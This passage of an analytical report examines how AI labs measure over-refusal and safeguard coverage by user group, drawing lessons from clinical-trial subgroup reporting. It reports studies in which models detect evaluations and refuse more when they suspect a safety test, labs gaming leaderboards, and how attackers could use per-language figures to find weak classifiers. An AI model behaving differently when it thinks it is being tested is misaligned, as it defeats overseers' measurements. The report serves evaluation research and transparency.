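| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

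On the harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about two points of their earlier results. Someone who followed only those results would have concluded that nothing had changed, although GPT-5.5 now answered almost half of the prompts it should have refused. Leaving out the results on harmless prompts, as xAI's filter figures do, is just as misleading. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* criticises this omission.

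The retest also shows how quickly a figure can go out of date, so a lab should attach a date and version to every rate and measure again whenever it changes a classifier. Labs could use the format of the change log in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, which lists each revision by date.

### How AI developers have treated other public tests

Any of these tricks would be consistent with the industry's past behavior. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they disclose this, and they also entered private versions themselves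 to see how much the practice helped.

Reporting only the best of several results would also make a classifier's rate of wrongful refusals look lower than it is. Suppose ten versions of a classifier all wrongly block 0.6% of harmless requests, and the lab tests each on 5,000 prompts. The results will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average about 0.43%. A lab that publishes this figure has cut its reported rate by more than a quarter, although the ten versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues would ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit how many private versions they can test, perhaps to three at once. A lab could give its system card the same protection by choosing its final version first and then testing it once more on new prompts.

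*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A lab could do the same in a table of refusal costs by taking the Hindi figure from one version of a model and the Arabic figure from another. Readers could rule this out only if the lab named the exact version and settings used for each figure.

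Companies can also spoil a test without meaning to. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that labs used for years to compare models, came from public code that the labs also used for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A test of how refusals burden users could become unreliable just as fast.

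Training on material similar to a test can raise a model's score even when the exact questions are new. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

So the prompts need to stay hidden, which is difficult because any prompt an outside tester sends through the API passes through the lab's computers. The tester could replace the prompts after each round, or get the lab to agree not to keep them. Marshall and colleagues offer their prompts to developers for testing before release, which helps a lab find its mistakes but also lets it train on the prompts. A tester could instead share one set of prompts with developers and score models on another set that stays hidden.

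### Models that recognise a test

Hidden prompts don't help if the model can tell that they belong to a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank the test as more test-like 89% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results don't show how often they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

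Some models behave differently when their reasoning mentions a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B hundreds of times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often made the model write about being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it suggested a test of ability and 79.8% when it suggested a test of safety. Overall, it refused 44.7% of the time. If the mentions caused the extra refusals, the test overstated the model's coverage in everyday use by about ten points.

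That is very uncertain, because a prompt that looks especially dangerous may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to settle the question by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. The insertions changed how often the model refused, but Zhuang and Aranguri give conflicting accounts of whether refusals rose or fell.

*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, provides newer evidence that is also mixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested it was being tested and in 39% when it didn't, and two other open models showed the same pattern. Overall, though, the researchers saw no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes. In one case the model noted that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test but still carried out the unsafe instruction. The researchers found no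 sign of such awareness in summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, though a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

These results all concern harmful requests, so the effect on refusals of harmless ones is an open question. A model that becomes more cautious during a test would refuse more harmless prompts there than in use, making its published figure too high. If it had instead learned to avoid over-refusal in tests, the figure would be too low. The error could also differ between groups. If the English prompts came from real users and the Hindi ones from a translation program, the Hindi prompts might look more like a test. Measuring on real traffic largely avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer the shadow-mode design for classifiers.

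### What an attacker could learn

A group with a low refusal cost may have an accurate safeguard or a weak one. Suppose a lab publishes costs of 1.0%, 1.1% and 0.9% for three languages and 0.1% for a fourth. The classifier may be unusually accurate in the fourth language, or it may hardly work in it. Yoon and colleagues suspected the second explanation for Qwen3, whose costs were low relative to English. An attacker who saw the published figures would have a reason to try the fourth language first, since its safeguard might be weak.

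But an attacker could get the same hint without the table. It takes about 1,100 harmless questions in each language to tell whether a mitigation affects 0.1% or 1% of them. At Fable 5's launch prices, testing four languages with 4,400 questions of the length assumed earlier would cost about $240, and asking them breaks no rule. One pseudonymous tester needed only 120 questions to find large differences between subjects. Publishing the table would save a determined attacker a day's work, though it might matter more for people who would not otherwise have looked. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats a technique as more serious if it is easier to find, and the same reasoning applies to a weak spot.

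Coverage is much harder for outsiders to measure. They have to send harmful requests, which can get their accounts banned, and they need enough expertise to know whether an answer would work. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A table of coverage by language and subject would give attackers information that professionals struggle to find. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for coverage by group than for cost by group.

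Labs already publish details about how strong their safeguards are. In the same card, Anthropic reports that its classifiers caught every harmful example in its cyber coverage test, and it gives the outside testers' results. It also names the subjects in which the model, without its production safeguards, handled long harmful conversations worse than its predecessor did. It would be odd to publish all this but withhold, for fear of helping attackers, the share of harmless Korean questions that a system prompt causes the model to refuse.

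Biological weapons need different handling, and Marshall and colleagues show how. They found one dangerous subject on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. They published the size of the gap but withheld the subject's name. Developers can identify the subject by running the prompts, and the public can see that a serious problem exists.

A lab could also delay its figures. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber and biology classifiers soon after launch, so figures published three months late would have described classifiers it no longer used. The delay would protect the current system unless the new classifiers had inherited the old ones' weaknesses. But a biologist choosing between products would only have figures for a version she can't buy.

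Coarse bands would be more useful to her. A lab could report whether each group's cost is below 1%, between 1% and 5%, between 5% and 20%, or above 20%. Anthropic's jailbreak scale already uses five bands, from "informational" to "critical". Attackers would learn little from a band, but users would not see their cost rise from 1.1% to 4.9%, and a lab could move a group's cost from 5.2% into a lower band with a trivial change.

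Regulators and vetted auditors could see the exact coverage for each group. Anthropic has promised US government partners early access to its models and their safeguards, and the chance to test new safeguards independently, so a channel for sharing these figures already exists. The public could get the exact burden on each group, a single pooled coverage figure, and a statement from the auditor that coverage is at least, say, 95% in every listed group. This would expose a lab that had cut Hindi speakers' refusals by switching off the Hindi safeguard, without showing attackers which language had the lowest coverage. For weapons classifiers, the lab could publish the burden on each group as a range instead of an exact figure.

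### Pressure to loosen safeguards

Publishing how mitigations burden different users might still make the public less safe if labs responded by loosening their safeguards. The user complaints discussed earlier are one reason they might do so, and a lab that loses biologists to a rival also has a commercial reason to relax its threshold.

Publishing the rate of wrongly blocked requests at several settings reduces this pressure, because readers can compare products at the same level of protection. Suppose lab X wrongly blocks 2% of a group's harmless requests at 95% coverage, and lab Y blocks 4% at 99%. If each lab published only that one figure, X would look better. But if X's curve shows that it would block 7% at 99% coverage, Y has the better classifier at that level, and X can't catch up merely by loosening its own. The comparison works only if both labs use the same harmful and harmless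 prompts, so an outside body would have to supply them.

This protection is weakest for the most dangerous requests. BioTIER has 249 prompts in its most dangerous category. By the rule of three used earlier, even a model that refused all of them could be answering about 1.2% of similar requests. If a lab loosened its weapons classifier enough to let through another 0.5%, a test of that size would show about one extra miss, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Anthropic's perfect result on its own cyber test has a related limitation, since a slightly looser classifier might also score 100%. Before loosening a weapons classifier, a lab should have to show an outside body the results of sustained attacks on the looser setting, because publishing coverage beside the burden on users isn't enough.

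Publishing how safeguards burden users can also lead to more precise classifiers. A lab that knows which harmless questions its classifier blocks can retrain it to let them through, and Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards was an improvement of this kind. Marshall and colleagues' results suggest there is often room for such improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points of coverage between May and July with almost no change on harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many harmful prompts as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and answered at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones. OpenAI likewise reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones overall, although needless refusals doubled on its separate biology test.

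Labs face pressure over refusals whether or not they publish rates. Interconnects noted that examples of Fable 5's filters being triggered were spreading online soon after its launch. A screenshot of a blocked question about protein can embarrass a company into loosening a classifier, even if such blocks are rare and the classifier is catching people who want to make a weapon. If the company published its refusal rate alongside coverage, it could at least cite those figures in response.

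## What clinical trials show about subgroup reporting

For more than 30 years, medical researchers have been under pressure to report results by group. Most of the differences they have claimed between groups rest on weak evidence, but by reporting groups separately they have also found harms that didn't show up in the averages.

Clinical trials report results by group because people respond differently to the same treatment. For example, women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem from their blood more slowly than men. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halved the recommended dose for women, because many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. Doctors who saw only an average over both sexes would have had no reason to prescribe women a lower dose.

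### How the duty grew

*Application of sex/gender-specific medicine in healthcare* traces the American rules to worries in the late 1980s about sex bias in trials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much US medical research, adopted a policy of including women, and Congress made it law in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The law also covers ethnic minorities. According to *Mental health research and evaluation in multicultural Australia*, researchers can't leave minorities out to save money, and they must design late-stage trials to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects these groups differently.

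NIH guidelines define a "valid analysis" as an unbiased one, and don't require it to have high statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. A trial can therefore meet this standard even if its comparison is too small to detect anything but a very large difference.

The 1993 law applies to research that NIH funds. In 1998 the FDA similarly required companies seeking approval for a new drug to present data on safety and effectiveness by sex, age and race. Section 907 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 ordered the agency to report on how well companies were doing this and to plan improvements. One result was Drug Trials Snapshots, short public web pages on newly approved drugs. Each page describes who took part in the trials and whether benefits or side effects differed by sex, race or age. Often the reported finding is that too few members of a group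 took part to tell. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, NIH-funded researchers must also submit results by sex and by race or ethnicity to a public registry, according to *Demographic representation in clinical trials for cell-based therapy*.

In December 2022 Congress went further and required drug and device makers to submit "diversity action plans" for their main trials. The plans would set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*. But Clinical Trials Arena reported that the requirement applies only to trials that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, and the FDA has published only a draft.

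The agency took that draft off its website in January 2025, after President Trump's order against diversity programmes (Osborne, *FDA diversity-in-trials rules evaporate after ‘strident’ Trump EO*, 2025). A court ordered the government to restore the page. The FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) was still a draft marked "Not for implementation" in August 2026, more than a year after the deadline for a final version. In separate guidance from December 2025, the FDA encourages companies to enrol a wider range of patients but doesn't ask for the plans. The law firm King & Spalding complains in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that this guidance also doesn't explain how the FDA will tell real differences between groups from chance. The 2022 duty is still law, but it doesn't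 yet seem to bind anyone.

European regulators have focused on how to interpret subgroup results. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) mainly advises the officials who assess trials. It defines a subgroup by characteristics "usually measured at baseline", before treatment starts (quoted in a presentation for the statisticians' federation EFSPI, 2025). The treatment can change anything that researchers measure later. If researchers compared only the patients who stayed well enough to exercise, for example, the drug might have affected who was in the group.

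Statisticians disagreed about the guideline. Rob Hemmings, who helped regulate medicines in Britain and Europe, argued for studying subgroups because patients and diseases vary. But in *Subgroup Analyses*, he also quoted a complaint submitted to the agency's consultation that such analyses "cause some confusion and muddle in most reports of clinical trials".

Many medical journals ask authors to follow a checklist called CONSORT, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues revised in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025). Authors should distinguish the analyses they planned from those they added after seeing the data. The accompanying *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also asks them to describe any correction for multiple tests, or to say that they made none. They should give a confidence interval for every effect and publish all the planned results, even the uninteresting ones. For yes-or-no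 outcomes such as death, they should report both the absolute and the relative change, because doctors and patients tend to overestimate a treatment's effect when they see only the relative one.

### Why "significant here, not there" misleads

Readers of a subgroup table can be misled if they check whether the treatment had a significant effect in each subgroup. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, from an international collaboration on breast cancer trials, illustrates this with an invented trial in which statisticians divide patients by whether they were born on an even or an odd day of the month.

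| Born on | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even day | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 22 of 500 (4.4%) | No |
| An odd day | 22 of 500 (4.4%) | 38 of 500 (7.6%) | Yes |
| Any day | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | Yes |

It looks as if the treatment works only for people born on odd days. But neither of the first two rows tests whether the effects differ from each other. For that, researchers use a test for interaction, which compares the two effects directly:

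*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the treatment's effects in the two groups, and each *SE* is the standard error of that effect, a measure of its uncertainty. The treatment cut deaths by 3.2 percentage points in the odd group and 0.8 in the even group, a difference of 2.4 points. The standard errors are about 1.5 and 1.2, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 and *z* is about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. The sensible conclusion is that the treatment prevents about two deaths per 100 patients in both groups.

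The standard warning about subgroup analysis comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4% of those on aspirin and 11.8% of those on the placebo had died of heart or vascular disease. The editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of results by subgroup. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the investigators agreed on condition that the table's first line compared patients by star sign.

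| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher |
| The other ten | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
| All | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

A doctor who believed the first row would have withheld aspirin from about one patient in six. About 24 of every 1,000 patients denied aspirin would have died needlessly.

An interaction test would not have helped here, although people often tell this story as an argument for using one. The two effects are 37 points apart, with a standard error of about 14, so *z* is about 2.7 and the difference is statistically significant (*P* < 0.01). But the test's reliability depends on how the groups were chosen, and the investigators picked Gemini and Libra after seeing the results. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and a test of one pair doesn't account for the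 other 65.

EBCTCG gives another example from an earlier trial, ISIS-1, of the heart drug atenolol. In the first day or so of treatment, Leos had 71% fewer deaths, while patients with other star signs averaged 24% fewer. By the end of the first week, Scorpio was the only sign with a significant benefit.

Real medical categories can mislead in the same way, and they are harder to dismiss. The ISIS-2 table also suggested that aspirin did not help people with diabetes or a previous heart attack, but the evidence for this was only about as strong as the evidence that its effect depended on star sign. Among patients with a previous heart attack, 38 of the 1,454 given aspirin had another one in hospital, compared with 66 of the 1,483 not given it. The investigators concluded that the overall result was usually the best guide to whether a treatment would help a particular group.

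### Why comparing groups takes so many patients

Splitting a trial's patients into two equal groups multiplies the standard error of the estimated effect by √2 in each group. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's multiplies it by √2 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes a trial four times the size of one that can detect the average effect itself.

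Differences are often smaller than that, and groups are rarely equal. If the smaller group makes up a share *q* of the patients, and the difference is *r* times as large as the average effect, then

patients needed = patients needed for the average effect × 1 / [*r*² × *q*(1 − *q*)]

provided that results vary about as much within one group as within the other. For a treatment whose average effect takes 1,000 patients to detect, the formula gives these numbers:

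| Smaller group's share | Difference as large as the average effect | Difference half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10% | about 11,000 | about 44,000 |

Sponsors normally pay for only enough participants to detect a trial's average effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect has about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between two equal groups. *Subgroup analysis and interpretation for phase 3 confirmatory trials*, a white paper by a working group of drug-trial statisticians, also describes the chance of detecting such differences as low. Most trials that report results by group are therefore too small to reliably find a real difference or rule one out.

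### How well the rules worked

The rules did more to change who takes part in trials than to make researchers report results by group. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* found that, in 363 NIH-funded trials involving children, most researchers stated their participants' race and ethnicity, and minorities were well represented. In *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, Stacie Geller and colleagues (2018) examined NIH-funded trials that leading journals published in 2015, more than 20 years after the law. Among trials that enrolled both sexes, only 26% reported any outcome by sex or adjusted for sex. The share was 13% for race and ethnicity.

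AI companies could comply with a vague rule in the same way. A system card could list the seven languages in a test but give a single refusal rate for all of them, like a trial report that lists which groups enrolled but not each group's results.

Researchers often report subgroup results that they hadn't planned to analyse. For *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (2014), Kasenda, Schandelmaier and colleagues read the confidential plans for 894 trials, with permission from six ethics committees. Only 252 of the plans mentioned a subgroup analysis, and only ten of those predicted the direction of a difference. The researchers found published articles for 515 of the trials. Of these, 246 reported results by subgroup, including 132 whose plans had mentioned no such analysis. Another 64 left out subgroup analyses that were in their plans.

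In 81 of the articles, the researchers said they had chosen subgroups in advance, but 28 of the corresponding plans contained no sign of it. Some of those 28 claims may still have been true, since 12 of the trials had a separate analysis plan that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't see. Habits may also have improved since ethics committees approved these trials between 2000 and 2003. Even so, a reader with only the article couldn't tell which of the 81 claims to believe.

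Claims of subgroup differences have mostly held up badly. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials*, found 117 such claims in the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. Later researchers had properly tried to confirm only five of those 46, and all five attempts failed. These results are discouraging, although five is a small number.

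*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings in cancer research. It covers 379 trials that tested 4,148 subgroup effects. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about 200 false positives even if no treatment worked differently in any group, yet only one trial corrected for this. Researchers in 55 of the trials made 101 claims of a difference between groups, and Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of those claims as having low or very low credibility.

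A false lead in a subgroup can take another trial to rule out. The ARTIST trial found no overall benefit from adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer, but its investigators saw a possible benefit in patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Before doctors adopted the treatment, the investigators ran a second trial on such patients, and it found no benefit either.

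Claims about sex differences have also had little effect on medical practice. *Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses* examined studies that combine the results of several trials and found 115 claims that a treatment worked differently in men and women, of which 27 had statistical support. UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult, mentioned four of the 27 and gave the same advice for both sexes in every case.

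None of this shows that treatments work equally well for everyone. Trials too small to confirm a difference are also too small to rule it out, so researchers have surely missed some real differences among the false ones.

### A harm that averages hid

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. Dark skin also absorbs some of the light. If the device reads too high, a patient who is dangerously short of oxygen can appear well, which doctors call occult hypoxemia.

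In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood samples taken within minutes. At one Michigan hospital, when the oximeter showed an acceptable oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, under 88%, in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The figures from a larger group of hospitals were 17.0% and 6.2%. About a sixth of the Michigan patients were Black, so a pooled figure would have been roughly 5%, much closer to the rate for White patients than to the rate for Black patients.

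*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern in US veterans' hospitals. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that oximeters missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from White children. A review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about what happened to patients afterwards, though it found some signs that Black patients whose low oxygen was missed get worse care.

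Oximeter makers fairly object that the figures from Sjoding and colleagues can't show which devices were at fault. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out that the study combined readings from several manufacturers' devices. A hospital that wanted to replace its oximeters would need separate results for each model.

The same paper notes that laboratory researchers had first reported the problem in 2005. It became a public issue only 15 years later, after a study of real patients. The FDA warned doctors about it in February 2021, and in January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test new oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance had asked for as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. Manufacturers had therefore been testing oximeters on people with dark skin, but on too few of them to reveal the error.

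### What labs and drug companies have in common

The oximeter is a better model for a system card than a drug trial is. An oximeter that misses low oxygen and a classifier that blocks a harmless question are both making errors, and users mainly want to know how often those errors happen to people like them. They can learn something from their own group's error rate even if nobody has shown that it differs from another group's. A lab would still need an interaction test to claim that a mitigation burdens one group more than another, but a finding such as "this classifier blocks 30% of harmless questions from nurses" is worth publishing without that test.

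Drug companies and AI labs both have an interest in the results they report, but drug companies are tempted to test too many subgroups and AI labs too few. A company whose drug has failed overall would like to find a group in which it works. Sherry and colleagues found that trials which missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup tests than successful ones, and were more likely to claim a difference without an interaction test. An AI lab has little to gain from discovering that its classifier blocks Hindi speakers more than English speakers. Medicine's strict standards of proof protect patients from unsupported claims that a drug works for some group. If a lab adopted those standards unchanged, it could test 200 prompts per language, find no significant difference, and declare its product fair, even though the test might be too small to detect a real difference.

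The CONSORT guidance recommends reporting a confidence interval for the difference between groups. Suppose a lab tests a mitigation on 200 harmless requests in each language and finds that it blocks 3% in English and 5% in Hindi. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly minus two to plus six. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the mitigation could still be blocking six more harmless requests per hundred in Hindi than in English.

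A lab that sets its groups and measures in advance should also publish that plan, with a date. Kasenda and colleagues could check researchers' claims that they had planned subgroup analyses in advance only because ethics committees gave them access to committee files. A dated public plan would let any reader make the same check.

The European definition of a subgroup also applies to AI mitigations, which can change who belongs to a group, just as drugs can. Suppose a lab defines "biologists" as users who asked at least 20 biology questions last month. If the biologists whom a new classifier blocks most often get annoyed and leave, the blocking rate among the rest will fall even though the classifier hasn't improved. The lab can avoid this by choosing the users, or the sample of requests, from before the classifier went live.

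### Where system cards differ from trials

No patient can both take a drug and not take it over the same five weeks, so a trial has to compare different people. A lab can send one prompt through a system twice, with a mitigation on and off. Suppose a model refuses 8% of a group's harmless prompts without a classifier, and the classifier blocks another 1%. If the lab used different prompts for the two settings, it would need about 16 times as many in each to measure that one point equally precisely, because it couldn't tell extra refusals from ordinary variation between prompts. (This assumes that the model answers a repeated prompt the same way. When it doesn't, the lab has to run each prompt several times and loses some of the advantage.)

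Extra samples are also cheap and quick to collect. A 44,000-patient trial might take a decade, whereas a lab can grade the tens of thousands of requests discussed earlier for a small part of a model's budget. False alarms are much less of a problem as a result, because a lab that sees a suspicious gap between Arabic and English can retest that comparison on fresh prompts within days. The ARTIST investigators needed a second trial to do the equivalent. It makes sense for medical researchers to be reluctant to explore many subgroups when confirmation takes years, but labs have much less reason to be.

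Doctors also have good reason to rely on the average result when a subgroup looks odd, since most patients share most of their biology. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* advises guideline writers to generally disregard a subgroup result unless the trial found a meaningful benefit overall. That rule would be a mistake in a system card. Labs design biology classifiers to treat biology differently from other subjects, so one should expect a large gap between virologists and accountants even when the average burden on users is close to zero. More scepticism about subgroup results is warranted for languages and dialects, where the evidence has pointed in different directions for different models.

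A drug stays the same after approval. Today's aspirin is the compound that ISIS-2 tested, so a result from 1988 is still useful. But Anthropic replaced two of Fable 5's classifiers within two months of launch. A single report before release, the basic unit of drug regulation, is therefore a poor fit for a system card. Regular checks on the product in use would work better. The FDA already relies on such checks for side effects that emerge after approval, and outside researchers made the oximeter problem public by running one on hospital records.

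Clinical trials can report results by the FDA's standard categories of sex, age and race because participants give this information on forms when they volunteer. AI labs mostly don't have it for their users, so they can't use the same categories, at least for routine reporting.

The largest difference from medicine is that an AI safeguard often protects people other than the user it restricts. A patient who takes aspirin gets both the stomach trouble and the protection against a heart attack, so a doctor can weigh the two for each group and stop prescribing it where the harm is greater. When a classifier blocks a virologist's question, the virologist loses the answer to protect people who might have died in an attack. Labs can't switch off the classifier for every group that loses more than it gains, because almost every group of harmless users would qualify, and attackers would pretend to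 belong to one. Safeguards against self-harm are closer to medicine, since the person refused may be the one protected.

Antibiotics are a better comparison for weapons classifiers. Doctors sometimes withhold them from patients with mild infections, partly to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, which mostly protects other people. Trial results for those patients can show how many extra days they are ill under this policy, but not whether the policy is right, because their data don't include that benefit. A table of the burdens that refusals place on users would likewise leave out the protection a classifier gives other people.
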